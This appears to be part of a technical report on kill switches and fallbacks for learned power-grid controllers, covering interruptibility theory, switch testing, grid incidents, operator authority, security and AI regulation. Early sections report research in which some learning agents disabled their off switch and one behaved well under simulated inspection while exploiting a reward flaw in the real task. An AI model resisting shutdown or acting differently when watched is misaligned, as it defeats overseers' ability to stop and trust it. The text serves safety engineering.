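Repeated interruptions can teach a controller the wrong behavior. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Similarly, a battery controller that operators often stop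 during disturbances could learn to respond weakly to them.

Whether this happens depends on how the learner values its next action. Two classic algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning target = r + γ × (the largest Q available in the next state)

Sarsa target = r + γ × (the Q of the action actually taken next)

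Here r is the reward just received, and γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. If an operator forces the next action, Sarsa includes that action in its target, so its values reflect a future with more interruptions. Q-learning uses the best action available, as if no further interruption would occur.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that the bias disappears over time with Q-learning but can persist with Sarsa. Sarsa needs only a small change to remove it. Its target must use an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one. The proofs for these algorithms assume a finite number of states and a learner that keeps trying every action in every state. This exploration requires the stop command to sometimes have no effect, although the command becomes more reliable over time. No grid operator could accept a kill switch that sometimes fails, so a grid controller would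 have to explore those states in simulation.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the result to other ways of overriding a learner. Whether an algorithm has the bias depends on the quantity it optimises. Earlier work had suggested that the bias affects "on-policy" algorithms, which learn the value of the policy they are following, but the modified Sarsa is on-policy and ignores interruptions just as Q-learning does. Methods that search for the policy with the highest total reward do take interruptions into account. In a small simulated world with an off switch, one such method and ordinary Sarsa learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning and the modified Sarsa left it alone.

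Ignoring overrides also has a drawback. In another test, an agent could take a small reward that made many of its later actions go wrong. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa took it because they also ignored this damage to their control. A grid controller of this type might fail to learn that a worn-out battery no longer follows its commands.

Q-learning is unaffected by an override only if the log records the action that the equipment carried out. If the log instead pairs the policy's proposed action with the result of the baseline's action, the learner treats the interruption as a property of the grid. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted periods is also likely to introduce a bias.

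Penalties need similar care. The microgrid study penalises the controller for triggering the automatic switch, which makes sense because the switch responds to a calculated risk of losing recoverability. But some manual stops are false alarms, so penalising all of them would teach the controller to avoid whatever tends to worry operators, whether or not it is dangerous.

A learner that maximises total reward may learn to behave differently under inspection. Langlois and Everitt simulated a supervisor who tested each policy in a simulation and blocked it in the real task if it had exploited a flaw in the reward. The reward-maximising method learned to behave properly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor caught it every time. Passing a simulator test is therefore weaker evidence of safety if training rewarded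 the policy for passing that test.

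## Testing the switch and returning the controller to service

A kill switch may sit unused for years and then have to work within seconds. Engineers therefore need to operate it on purpose, together with the baseline controller behind it, and to plan how the adaptive controller will return to service afterwards. No utility appears to have published such tests for a learned controller. The evidence comes from failures of conventional control systems and from one simulated microgrid. (The numbers in the worked examples are invented.)

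### Four stages of testing

Testing starts in simulation, where engineers can switch controllers thousands of times without risk to the grid. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark designed with French, British and German grid operators, offers standard control tasks with the operators' own rules and safety constraints. Malik names rare disturbances and unfamiliar grid layouts among the obstacles to deployment, so engineers should spend most of the simulated time on those.

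Damare and colleagues changed the layout of their microgrid by disconnecting the diesel generator, or both the generator and the battery, after the voltage had settled. In 100 runs of each kind, the neural controller kept the voltage in its target band, and the voltage settled only 0.11% to 0.13% lower. Because the neural controller handled these changes, the runs did not test a switch during a disturbance.

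The next stage is hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects the real controller, relay and communication equipment to a computer that simulates the grid in real time. It exposes timing and wiring problems that a pure simulation misses. The microgrid study did part of this by running its neural network on a separate computer. But the decision module ran inside the simulator, so the experiment did not test any switching hardware.

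In shadow mode, the controller and the switch both run on live data, including errors that nobody thought to simulate, but the controller's commands are not sent to the grid. The switch logs when it would have acted, and engineers compare the log with what happened on the grid. Because the grid never responds to the controller's commands, a controller that would drive an oscillation can look harmless in this test.

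Finally, the controller acts on real equipment with limited authority, much as the Pacific DC Intertie controller did during its four weeks of unattended operation. Operators deliberately trigger the switch, first on a quiet day, to check that the baseline controller takes over.

| Fault to inject | Simulation | Hardware in the loop | Shadow mode | Limited authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen data | Freeze each input while the grid changes | Disconnect the link at the sending end | Freeze the controller's copy of a value | Repeat with one input |
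| Delay | Increase it until control fails | Slow down the real network link | Delay the copy and compare commands | Small delays only |
| Wrong sign | Reverse every input and output | Swap wires and status contacts | Reverse the copy | Do not inject |
| Lost communication | Try short, long and repeated losses | Unplug cables, power off servers | Block the live feed | Disconnect on a quiet day |
| Switch in mid-disturbance | Switch at many points in each disturbance | Repeat the worst cases | Log what the switch would have done | Switch during a small planned disturbance |
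| Failure of the baseline controller | Remove it at the moment of handover | Crash its software | Stop the standby copy | Practise the next fallback while the baseline is healthy |

A reversed sign is too dangerous to test on the live grid. If the 50-megawatt solar plant injected 12 Mvar instead of absorbing it, the voltage would rise to 9% above nominal.

### Making the faults realistic

A test for frozen data can easily miss the real fault. At TenneT Germany in January 2019, according to ENTSO-E, the communication link sent a measurement only when it changed, so a dead link looked the same as a steady flow. The equipment also copied a single measurement into both inputs of the load-frequency controller, so the inputs always matched, and staff took this as a sign that the data were sound. A test that froze only one input would have made them differ, giving false reassurance that comparing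 them would reveal the fault. To reproduce the fault, engineers would have had to disconnect the link at its far end.

A five-minute test would have shown almost no error, because the frozen value, 723 megawatts of exports to Austria, was correct when the link failed. The error grew later, as German wind generation fell from 34 gigawatts to 4 and the four lines ended up importing as much as 330 megawatts.

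Tests should cover the alarms as well. The good practices ENTSO-E lists from after the incident include an alarm for any cross-border measurement that barely changes for about a minute. European operators also agreed on an alarm based on electrical time, which is measured by counting the cycles of the alternating current. It sounds when electrical time drifts at least 6 seconds from atomic clocks within 4 hours. If the frequency is 0.03 hertz too low, the drift reaches 6 seconds in about 2.8 hours, whereas the 2019 fault lasted 44 hours.

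#### When the standby fails too

NERC's *Loss of Automatic Generation Control During Routine Update* (2020) describes a failure of both the active and the standby controller. The company had two control centres, each able to run automatic generation control (AGC). On 10 December 2019, staff installed a weekly software update at the standby centre. The dispatcher then moved control there so that staff could update the other centre. After about 75 minutes, a critical task crashed. The dispatcher switched back to the first centre, which by then had the same update, and the same task crashed there too.

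The cause was an alarm message that had grown from 79 to 81 characters in a space that held 80. The message appeared only when a figure for unplanned power exchanges changed by more than 200 megawatts, so the software had run normally until then. With no AGC left, the dispatcher told power plants to hold their current output.

NERC advises operators to test even the smallest change, run the updated system in parallel before giving it control, and allow time for problems to appear before updating the second centre. By the same reasoning, operators should never update a baseline controller at the same time as the adaptive controller it protects.

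Staff also need practice. White & Case's *Nevada Power Company (NEVP), FERC Docket No. NP15-29-000 (May 28, 2015)* (2015), a law firm's case summary, describes how lost line measurements gave Nevada Power a wrong value for its area control error. An operator switched off automatic generation control (AGC) but then failed to adjust generation by hand, and AGC stayed off for 57 minutes. A drill that ends when the switch operates would have missed this failure.

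### What a run of successful tests proves

The 3/N limit for false alarms also applies to a switch that has never failed in a test. If the switch fails with probability p each time, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

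| Successful trials without a failure | Upper bound on failure probability | Time needed at one trial a week |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 7 months |
| 300 | 1% | 6 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 58 years |

Thirty successful drills are compatible with a switch that fails one time in ten. One failure among the 30 would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 15%.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real emergencies. Software that passes a test once will usually pass an identical test every time, so 30 repetitions may provide little more evidence than one. The AGC software of December 2019 could have passed any number of handovers that did not include the message that made it fail.

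In the microgrid study, the decision module prevented a violation in all 19 dangerous cases that the researchers found. Because they searched for these cases instead of sampling them at random, the results don't establish a failure probability. Nineteen random trials without a failure would support one below about 15%. The main evidence for the switch is its mathematical proof, but the tests are still useful for checking that the program and the model match the proof's assumptions.

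### How often to test a rarely used switch

A switch can also break while nobody is using it. Suppose that hidden faults occur at a constant rate of r per hour and that a test every T hours finds and repairs them. The probability of a hidden fault is close to zero just after a test and rises to about rT just before the next one. On average,

probability of failure on demand ≈ rT/2

With a failure rate r of 0.000001 per hour and one test a year (8,760 hours), the probability that the switch fails in an emergency is about 0.0044, or roughly one in 230. Monthly tests would reduce it to about 0.00037.

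The failure rate is hard to establish. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.000001 per hour, engineers would need three million hours of operation without a failure, equivalent to running 342 identical switches for a year. They can instead use records of similar relays and timers, but these provide little information about new software.

A test that covers only part of the system leaves some faults undiscovered. Suppose a yearly drill opens the relay but never lets the baseline controller take over, so it misses a tenth of the possible faults. If those faults stay hidden until an overhaul after ten years, the average probability of failure rises from 0.0044 to 0.0083.

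Very frequent tests have a cost too. If the adaptive controller keeps running while each test puts the switch out of action for s hours, the average probability becomes

rT/2 + s/T

which is lowest at T = √(2s/r). For a one-hour test, that is about every 59 days, with a probability of 0.0014. Engineers can do better by shortening the test or by installing a second switch.

Two independent switches tested together once a year would both be broken about 0.003% of the time. But if one fault in ten disables both, the figure rises to about 0.046%, some 18 times as high. A single fault can affect both, as with the faulty update shared by the two AGC centres.

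### The condition for switching back

In the original Simplex architecture, as Phan and colleagues point out, the baseline controller stays in charge forever once it takes over. Newer designs can return control automatically. The 2022 condition from Damare and colleagues has two parts, and both must hold:

h(x) ≥ m × η × |dh/dt|

x lies inside the admissible range after shrinking it by m periods of movement

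Here h is the barrier certificate, η is the control period, and m is a number greater than 1. The first part means that h, at its present rate of change, would take at least m periods to reach zero. The second part makes it unlikely that the state will leave the operating limits in that time.

The condition for leaving the adaptive controller checks only one period ahead. If the system returned as soon as that condition became false, small fluctuations near the boundary could make control switch back and forth. Returning late is also less serious than leaving too late, since it usually only reduces performance, while leaving too late can make the grid unrecoverable. In the microgrid, the baseline controller stayed in charge for an average of 7 or 8 periods with m = 2, and 16 to 19 periods with m = 4. Even the longest average was only about 0.06 seconds.

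The return condition can allow control to go back to a controller that is still faulty, as in the earlier example of a self-feeding deviation. There, a faulty controller is pushing at full strength in the wrong direction, and the baseline controller takes over at a deviation of 1.89. One period later, the deviation is 1.88 and h is 0.45 and rising slowly, so the return condition holds even for m = 4. If the faulty controller gets control back, its first command raises the deviation to 2.19, which the baseline controller can no longer correct.

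Damare and colleagues describe the return condition as a heuristic that does not affect safety. The example shows that this is true only if the decision module also checks the returning controller's first command. Phan and colleagues make this requirement explicit by stating that the leaving condition must be false wherever the return condition is true.

One of their two return rules requires a minimum distance from the switching boundary. The other requires simulating the adaptive controller for several periods and returns control only if none of them would trigger a switch. In the example, the switch removes the faulty controller only when the deviation exceeds 1.66, and a four-period simulation would delay its return until the deviation was below 0.63. The baseline controller needs about five seconds to bring the deviation down from 1.89 to 0.63. The faulty controller would then push it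 back up in half a second, and the cycle would repeat. A strict return condition slows the switching but cannot repair the controller.

### The minimum time between switches

Frequent switching can destabilise a grid even if each controller is stable on its own. Control engineers guard against this with a dwell time, a minimum time between switches. Suppose each controller has a Lyapunov function V that shrinks at a rate of at least λ while that controller is in charge. The two controllers have different functions, so V can grow by a factor of up to μ at each switch. After N switches in t seconds,

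V(t) ≤ μᴺ × e^(−λt) × V(0)

The right-hand side shrinks over time only if N × ln μ is less than λt. The average time between switches, t/N, must therefore satisfy

t/N > ln μ / λ

With μ = 4 and λ = 0.2 per second, the minimum is (ln 4)/0.2, or about 7 seconds. The bound on V would grow by 47% with each switch if the controllers switched every 5 seconds, and shrink by 46% if they switched every 10 seconds.

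This average dwell time is the minimum that guarantees stability, though a particular grid might tolerate faster switching. Two quick switches are acceptable if a long enough quiet period follows, because only the average matters. A dwell timer should delay only the return to the adaptive controller, since waiting 7 seconds to leave a dangerous one could be disastrous. The calculation assumes that both controllers stabilise the grid, which operators doubt after an emergency switch.

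People need much longer than 7 seconds to resolve that doubt. After noticing the low frequency in January 2019, European operators took almost a day to trace it to TenneT's frozen measurements. The programmers who repaired the AGC software in December 2019 had a permanent fix the same day, but they could trace the crash to a line of code, and a bad decision by a neural network may have no such obvious cause.

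Automatic return therefore suits brief, well-understood interruptions, such as the temporary loss of a measurement. Even then, the system should limit the number of returns. After a third switch within an hour, for example, it could leave the baseline controller running until someone has investigated.

### Returning the controller to service

After a serious fault, the return can follow six steps. The example is the 300-megawatt battery controller.

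1. **Diagnose the fault.** Engineers save the measurements, commands and version numbers before they restart anything, and replay them in simulation. The diagnosis is convincing if the replay reproduces the failure and the proposed repair prevents it.
2. **Restore an approved version.** This can be the last good version or a repaired one that has passed the full set of tests.
3. **Run it in shadow mode.** The trial has to include conditions like those in which the fault occurred. If the controller failed during the evening rise in demand, a week of quiet nights is no substitute.
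4. **Match the outputs.** If the baseline controller has the batteries at 200 megawatts and the adaptive controller wants 300, a bumpless transfer starts at 200 and phases in the difference.
5. **Reconnect with limited authority.** At first, the adaptive controller may move the output by no more than 30 megawatts from the baseline controller's command. Suddenly removing that contribution would shift the frequency of the 10-gigawatt grid by less than 0.01 hertz once it settles.
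6. **Widen the authority in steps.** The limit could rise to 75, 150 and then 300 megawatts. Each stage should end with a deliberate switch-off, because a drill at 30 megawatts does not show how the grid copes with losing 150.

If each of the four levels lasts two weeks, the last two steps take eight weeks, and the fallback has to remain available throughout.

Operators may have to restore an earlier version before investigating the fault. Hatch (2023), in *NERC Lessons Learned*, describes a company whose AGC sent invalid set-points to power plants after a quarterly update of its grid model. The company went back to the previous model first and investigated afterwards, which made sense because the update was the obvious likely cause. Meanwhile, its operators reduced demand from pumps and called power plants to ask them to raise output. The company later corrected the AGC and used it with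 the new model.

The error arose when software translated the model from one format to another. Hatch recommends comparing every field of the old and new databases, including those that have never caused trouble, and rerunning earlier tests to check that the new model gives similar or better results. For a learned controller, that comparison should include the scaling and limits around the policy.

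### Keeping a disabled function visible

Testing and repair require disabling parts of the system, and someone has to remember to enable them again. *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, describes how a forgotten setting at MISO, which monitored the grid across much of the Midwest, contributed to the 2003 blackout, the largest in North American history.

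MISO used a state estimator, a program that works out the condition of the grid from incomplete measurements. A second program then checked whether the grid could survive the next outage. At about 12:15, the estimator produced a poor result because its model still showed a disconnected line as in service. An analyst turned off the automatic trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, corrected the model, and got good results from both programs by 13:07. But he forgot to turn the trigger back on before he went to lunch.

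Staff discovered the omission at about 14:40. Another line had failed at 14:02, but the model did not include the failure, so the estimator still could not find a solution. Staff corrected this and completed a new outage check by 15:41. Full automatic operation resumed by 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

The forgotten trigger probably delayed MISO's outage check, but the Task Force considers computer failures at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy, and the loss of its lines after contact with trees, the most important causes of the blackout. MISO also regarded its programs as still under development. With the trigger on, the estimator would have failed within minutes of the 14:02 outage, about half an hour before staff noticed a problem. At the same pace of investigation, they could have had a working outage check shortly after 15:05, when FirstEnergy lost the first of its key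 lines. They had it at 15:41, and the Task Force thinks that by 15:46 even disconnecting a large number of customers might have come too late.

A protective function can be disabled by accident. NERC's *Incorrect Field Modification and RAS Operation Lead to Partial System Collapse* (2018) describes an August 2017 incident in which a technician set a status contact to the wrong position during maintenance. The protective relays then received a signal that a closed switch was open. As a result, one protection function treated the line's normal flow as a short circuit, and an automatic emergency scheme could not detect the loss of that line.

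The owner received no indication that part of the scheme was disabled. The next day, rising power flow caused the faulty protection to disconnect the line. The emergency scheme did not respond as designed, and a large part of the company's grid separated from the rest. NERC suggests an alarm that activates whenever such a function becomes blocked.

The risk matters for a kill switch because testing may require technicians to block it temporarily. If they forget to unblock it after one yearly test in 200, and nobody notices until the next test, the mistake adds 0.005 to the average probability of failure on demand, more than the 0.0044 from hidden equipment faults. The control room display should therefore show whether the adaptive controller, the baseline controller and the switch are each available, and who disabled any that are not. Every temporary block should also have a deadline, with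 an alarm that sounds if the function is still off at that time.

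## Who may use the switch, and how it is secured and regulated

A working switch is useful only if someone on duty may press it, and it is dangerous if the wrong person can. The evidence on both points consists mostly of legal texts, official guidance and accidents with conventional equipment. (Figures without a named source are illustrations.)

### Which decisions a person can make in time

A person can make the decision if

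time to notice + time to decide + time to hand over < time until the grid is unrecoverable

If an operator needs 60 seconds to notice and understand an alarm, and the handover takes another 10, any problem that becomes unrecoverable within 70 seconds needs an automatic switch.

| Problem | Time available | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway voltage, as in the microgrid study | 9 milliseconds | Automatic switch |
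| Cascade of disconnections, as in Spain | 24 seconds | Automatic switch |
| Swing that doubles every 44 seconds | One to three minutes | Automatic switch, unless an operator acts first |
| Overloaded line | A few minutes | Operator, with a prepared response |
| Small but lasting frequency error | Hours | Operator, after checking the measurements |
| Ageing policy | Days or weeks | Engineers |

When a swing is growing, the system could announce that it will hand over in 30 seconds unless an operator objects. The operator can then stop a false alarm, and the handover still goes ahead if a distracted operator misses the announcement. However, the swing grows by about 60% during the wait.

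Nine security agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) on 3 December 2025. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in the decisions. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

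That advice is hard to apply literally to fast control. Shamseldein's simulated controller proposes 36,000 commands an hour, too many for people to approve one by one. People can instead approve in advance the permitted range of commands, the switching condition and each new version of the policy. CISA and its partners suggest a similar approach for AI that updates control logic, using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to determine when a person steps in.

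The agencies are stricter about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These models can produce plausible but false data, and the agencies write that such models "almost certainly should not" be used to make safety decisions for industrial equipment.

### Authority to stop without asking first

In its November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC says human operators should have final authority. Operators can overrule an advisory system by ignoring its recommendation, but they have little authority over a closed-loop controller unless the operator on shift may use the kill switch without phoning a manager first.

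Operators also need to know that they will not be fired for an honest mistake. The task force that investigated the 2003 North American blackout recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation if they shed load (deliberately disconnect customers) under approved guidelines. The same protection makes sense for stopping a controller, because an operator who fears blame is likely to wait for more evidence.

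Operators who may stop a controller need not also be allowed to override the automatic switch and keep it running. If they could always do so, a wrong guess during a fast event could put the grid in a state it can't recover from. A veto is reasonable only where there is time to correct a mistaken one. Restarting the controller should take longer and involve more people than stopping it, a principle that the physical key on the Pacific DC Intertie controller also follows.

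The operator should only have to decide whether to stop the AI controller, since engineers have already chosen the fallback. Choosing among five fallbacks would take time and make mistakes more likely.

A large battery may have an owner, a grid operator that depends on it and a supplier that maintains its software. The owner will probably notice an overheating battery first, while the grid operator knows how losing the battery's output would affect the rest of the grid. A workable rule would let the owner stop the controller immediately if people or equipment are in danger. For any other stop, the owner would call the grid operator and agree on how quickly to change the battery's output. The supplier would need permission from either the owner or the grid operator to stop the controller.

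### Showing which controller is in charge

The operator's display should show which controller is active. An operator who believes that the adaptive controller is regulating the voltage will wait for it to respond, which may be a mistake if the baseline controller has taken over. The display should get this information from the switch itself, because the adaptive controller's software might report that it is in control even when none of its commands reach the equipment.

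The display should also show the reason for the last switch and how long the fallback can last. If batteries have to supply 300 megawatts until power plants take over, "110 minutes left" is much more useful than "backup mode".

CISA and its partners recommend adding AI monitoring to the screens operators already use. They also recommend logging the AI's actions under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. Otherwise, investigators might find that the plant's settings changed at 14:02 but be unable to tell whether the learned policy, the baseline controller or a technician changed them.

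### Keeping manual skills

A more reliable adaptive controller leaves operators less prepared for its failure, because they get less practice with the fallback. If the controller runs 99.5% of the time, the fallback runs for about 44 hours a year, which gives each of five crews sharing the shifts about nine hours of practice. At 99.95%, each crew gets less than an hour.

The agencies warn about this loss of skill. They suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration or what they see and hear, and to respond when it is wrong. They add that false alarms from AI can distract operators and cause needless downtime.

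Crews need scheduled practice at running the grid without the adaptive controller. If each of the five crews works one eight-hour shift a month with the controller off, each gets 96 hours of practice a year, and the grid runs without the controller for 480 hours, or about 5.5% of the year. Most of these shifts would be quiet, so crews also need a simulator to practise for disturbances.

Advisory systems can erode skills too. ERCOT expects machine learning to help its operators decide faster at critical moments. Losing that help at such a moment would be hardest for operators who rely on it, because they would have little time to work without it.

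### Cutting the output instead of asking the software to stop

A stop request sent to the AI software works only if the software can carry it out. The software may have crashed, or an intruder may have altered it. In the small simulated world described earlier, some learning methods learned to disable their off switch.

A switch on the output path, where the Simplex architecture puts its decision module, avoids this dependence. Once the switch operates, the adaptive controller can keep calculating, but its commands have no effect.

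The switch has to be independent of the adaptive controller. It needs its own power supply, so that a failure in the computer room does not disable both the switch and the controller's computer. An automatic switch also needs measurements that do not pass through the AI software, since a faulty program could send it values that wrongly appear normal. The AI software should be unable to change the switch's settings. It can send the switch a heartbeat signal, but the switch should accept nothing else from it.

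A switch that blocks only one path from the controller to the equipment may not be enough. At the 50-megawatt solar plant, the learned controller might send commands through the plant's control computer but also have access to the inverter manufacturer's cloud service and to an account that can change the inverters' default settings. A relay on the first path would leave the other two open. Engineers should list every route by which the software can affect the equipment, remove the ones it doesn't need, and make the switch block the rest.

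A kill switch can be designed to disconnect the adaptive controller whenever the switch loses power. A blown fuse then causes a needless handover to the baseline controller, but a switch without power can't leave a faulty adaptive controller connected. This design is better where the baseline controller is good. Where a handover is risky, a backup battery for the switch, with an alarm when it starts to discharge, gives staff time to repair the power supply before a handover.

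### The switch as a target

An attacker can do harm by blocking a kill switch when operators need it or by triggering it when they don't. To trigger it, the attacker doesn't need to know how the learned policy works, and can choose the worst moment, such as when the 300-megawatt batteries are discharging at full power.

A deliberate attack also undermines the usual calculation of reserves. In the earlier example, the largest power station and the batteries could share one reserve because they were unlikely to fail together, but an attacker who can disable both may make them fail at the same time.

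One defence is to require several signals to agree. For example, a signal channel might have a 1% chance of failing when the controller needs to be stopped, and a 1% chance each year of developing a fault that keeps sending a false stop signal until the next annual test.

| Arrangement | Chance of failing to stop a faulty controller | Chance of a false stop in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% |
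| Two channels, either can stop | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two channels, both must agree | 2% | 0.01% |
| Three channels, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Three channels perform well on both counts, so they are a good choice for an automatic switch. But the calculation assumes that the channels fail independently. If all three use the same network, an intruder on that network may be able to trigger or block them all. One channel could instead be a direct wire from a sensor, and the operator's button should trigger the switch on its own.

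A remote switch also needs a rule for a lost connection. If a lost connection stops the controller, an attacker can cause a false stop by cutting a cable, but if it has no effect, the same cut disables the remote switch. A reasonable compromise is to raise an alarm immediately, keep the local button and automatic triggers working, and start a timer. If the connection is still down when the timer expires, the controller ramps down to its fallback. An attacker can still force this handover, but it will be gradual and staff will be warned first.

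### What protection costs in delay

Safeguards against misuse can delay use of the switch, and some problems grow quickly. Suppose a faulty controller is driving a 50-megawatt swing that doubles every 44 seconds, and an operator decides after 60 seconds to stop it.

| Protection | What it prevents | Added delay | Swing when the controller stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | None | 129 MW |
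| Cover over the button | Accidental presses | 2 seconds | 133 MW |
| Digital signature on a remote command | Forged commands | Milliseconds | 129 MW |
| Personal login | Use by unauthorised people | 20 seconds | 176 MW |
| Approval by a second person in the room | Mistakes, misuse by one insider | 60 seconds | 331 MW |
| Phone call to another control room | Stops that surprise neighbouring grids | 3 minutes | Over 2,000 MW |

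Protective relays would probably break up the grid before the swing reached the last value, so a phone call suits planned stops, not emergencies. A login is a poor choice for a button inside a locked and staffed control room, because the door already keeps most outsiders away, but it makes more sense for a remote connection.

Digital signatures do not stop someone from recording a genuine stop command and sending it again later, so each command should also contain a time and a serial number that let the switch reject copies. Signatures add little delay, but even a few milliseconds may be too long for the fastest systems. A switch like the one in the microgrid study therefore belongs in the same cabinet as the controller, connected by a short wire and secured by a lock on the door.

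Requiring a second approval is worthwhile only if it saves more by preventing false stops than the delay costs in real emergencies. Suppose a real emergency occurs once in ten years and an extra minute adds $1 million of damage, or $100,000 a year on average. Suppose also that false stops occur once in five years and cost $200,000 each. If a second person prevents nine out of ten false stops, the saving is $36,000 a year, less than the added damage, so in this case a single operator should be able to stop the controller.

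For a fleet of 200,000 homes, a false stop might cost $5 million. At the same rates, requiring a second approval would save $900,000 a year. One operator could therefore be allowed to stop a single region, with two people needed to stop the whole fleet.

The best protection may be to make a false stop less harmful. With the random delays and ramps described earlier, a forged fleet-wide stop takes effect gradually, so operators can notice and cancel it. The delays also slow a genuine stop, so a separate, better-protected command should be able to skip them.

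### Switches that belong to someone else

A supplier with remote access may have a kill switch that the utility does not control. In May 2025, Reuters cited three unnamed sources who said that someone in China had disabled solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024. They said the incident led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. Reuters could not establish how many inverters were affected or whether the grid was disturbed.

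The same report said that US experts who take equipment apart to check its security had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made inverters and in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Those in the batteries included cellular radios. Two unnamed sources said the devices could let someone bypass a firewall. Reuters did not learn how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined, and a hidden radio does not prove that anyone intended to misuse it. But a utility that cuts off its official connection to a supplier can't be sure that no other connection exists.

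An adaptive controller gives its supplier more reasons to stay connected than a conventional one does, such as providing updates, monitoring and computing power. CISA and its partners advise utilities to ask whether a product can run on site without constant access to the supplier's cloud. Contracts should state when AI features can be turned off and leave that decision to the operator. Suppliers should also tell customers when they find signs that the AI can give bad advice or take inappropriate action.

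The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access into it. This suits an advisory tool, because a person can enter its recommendations by hand. A closed-loop controller has to send commands to equipment, so a cloud-based one needs the inbound path that the agencies want to avoid. This is a strong reason to run closed-loop controllers on site.

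#### Tools that depend on a hosted model

A grid tool may also rely on a large general-purpose model that an AI company runs in its own data centres. If the company turns the model off, the tool stops working, even if the tool itself has no fault. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this business continuity concern about a bill in the US Congress.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require certain AI companies to be able to stop their models and cut off users. It covers models trained with more than $100 million of computing power, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A neural network that regulates voltage in one region takes far less computing power to train, so the bill would affect utilities mainly as customers of the companies it covers.

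Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down its model after a serious incident. Such incidents include a model pursuing goals its developer or operator did not intend, for example by disobeying instructions in a setting related to critical infrastructure. An incident at one utility could therefore lead to an order affecting every customer of the same model. The company would have to notify users as far as practicable, but the bill sets no minimum notice period, and an appeal would not suspend the order.

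When writing the detailed rules, the department would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It would also have to consider a graduated response that includes moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Neither provision guarantees a backup, so a utility that uses a hosted model has to provide its own.

The bill is not law and was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Its sponsor wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. In the Senate, an attempt to fast-track a separate kill-switch bill failed on 16 September. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the Senate bill would let AI companies decide whether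 to use the switch. Senator Rand Paul objected that such a broad requirement could affect AI throughout the economy.

### What is required and what is only advised

The December 2025 guidance is the most specific official advice on falling back from AI in industrial control. It recommends that every process using AI be able to revert to traditional automation or manual operation. It also advises owners to set thresholds for returning to a non-AI system, such as a minimum level of AI performance, and to add instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI to their emergency plans.

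All of this is explicitly voluntary. The document leaves the engineering to the owner and gives no figures for how fast a handover should be or how often to test it. The agencies acknowledge that international technical standards for AI are mostly designed for office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial control.

Some binding rules that were not designed for AI controllers still apply to them. For instance, NERC's CIP-010 covers software changes on important grid control systems in North America, but it does not require a kill switch.

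#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to such a requirement. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can override an output or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

A grid controller needs more than a software stop to halt in a safe state. A sensible reading of the article would also include the handover to the baseline controller, so the provider would need to know which fallback the utility uses.

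Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust and secure, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. Security includes protection against manipulated training data. If a system keeps learning in service, its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs distort the data used for later operation. A controller that learns from periods when it was interrupted could have this problem.

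The Act is less clear about which grid controllers count as high-risk. Its list of high-risk systems includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. It defines a safety component partly by whether its failure endangers people or property, which could easily apply to a controller that keeps voltage within limits. But an explanatory passage in the Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure and are not necessary for it to function. A controller that the grid depends on from minute to minute might not fit that description.

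This would be an odd result, because the controllers that are hardest to stop safely could be exempt from the duty to make them stoppable. A learned system that watches for dangerous conditions seems more likely to be covered than one that only lowers fuel costs. Regulators or courts may have to settle the cases in between. They have more time because the EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

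#### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana considered a much more direct requirement. State senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) in January 2025 with a section on shutting down AI that controls critical infrastructure. The governor signed a very different version, without that requirement, on 16 April.

| Subject | Bill as introduced | Law as enacted |
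|---|---|---|
| AI systems covered | Any machine-learning system that fully or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility | Only those designed to make, or contribute substantially to, a "consequential decision" |
| Disabling the AI | The deployer must be able to return to human control within a reasonable time | No such duty |
| Effects of a shutdown | The deployer must consider disruptions, as appropriate | No such duty |
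| Risk management policy | Includes a fallback and a plan for continuing without the AI, with annual review and testing | Must be reasonable and consider a recognised framework |

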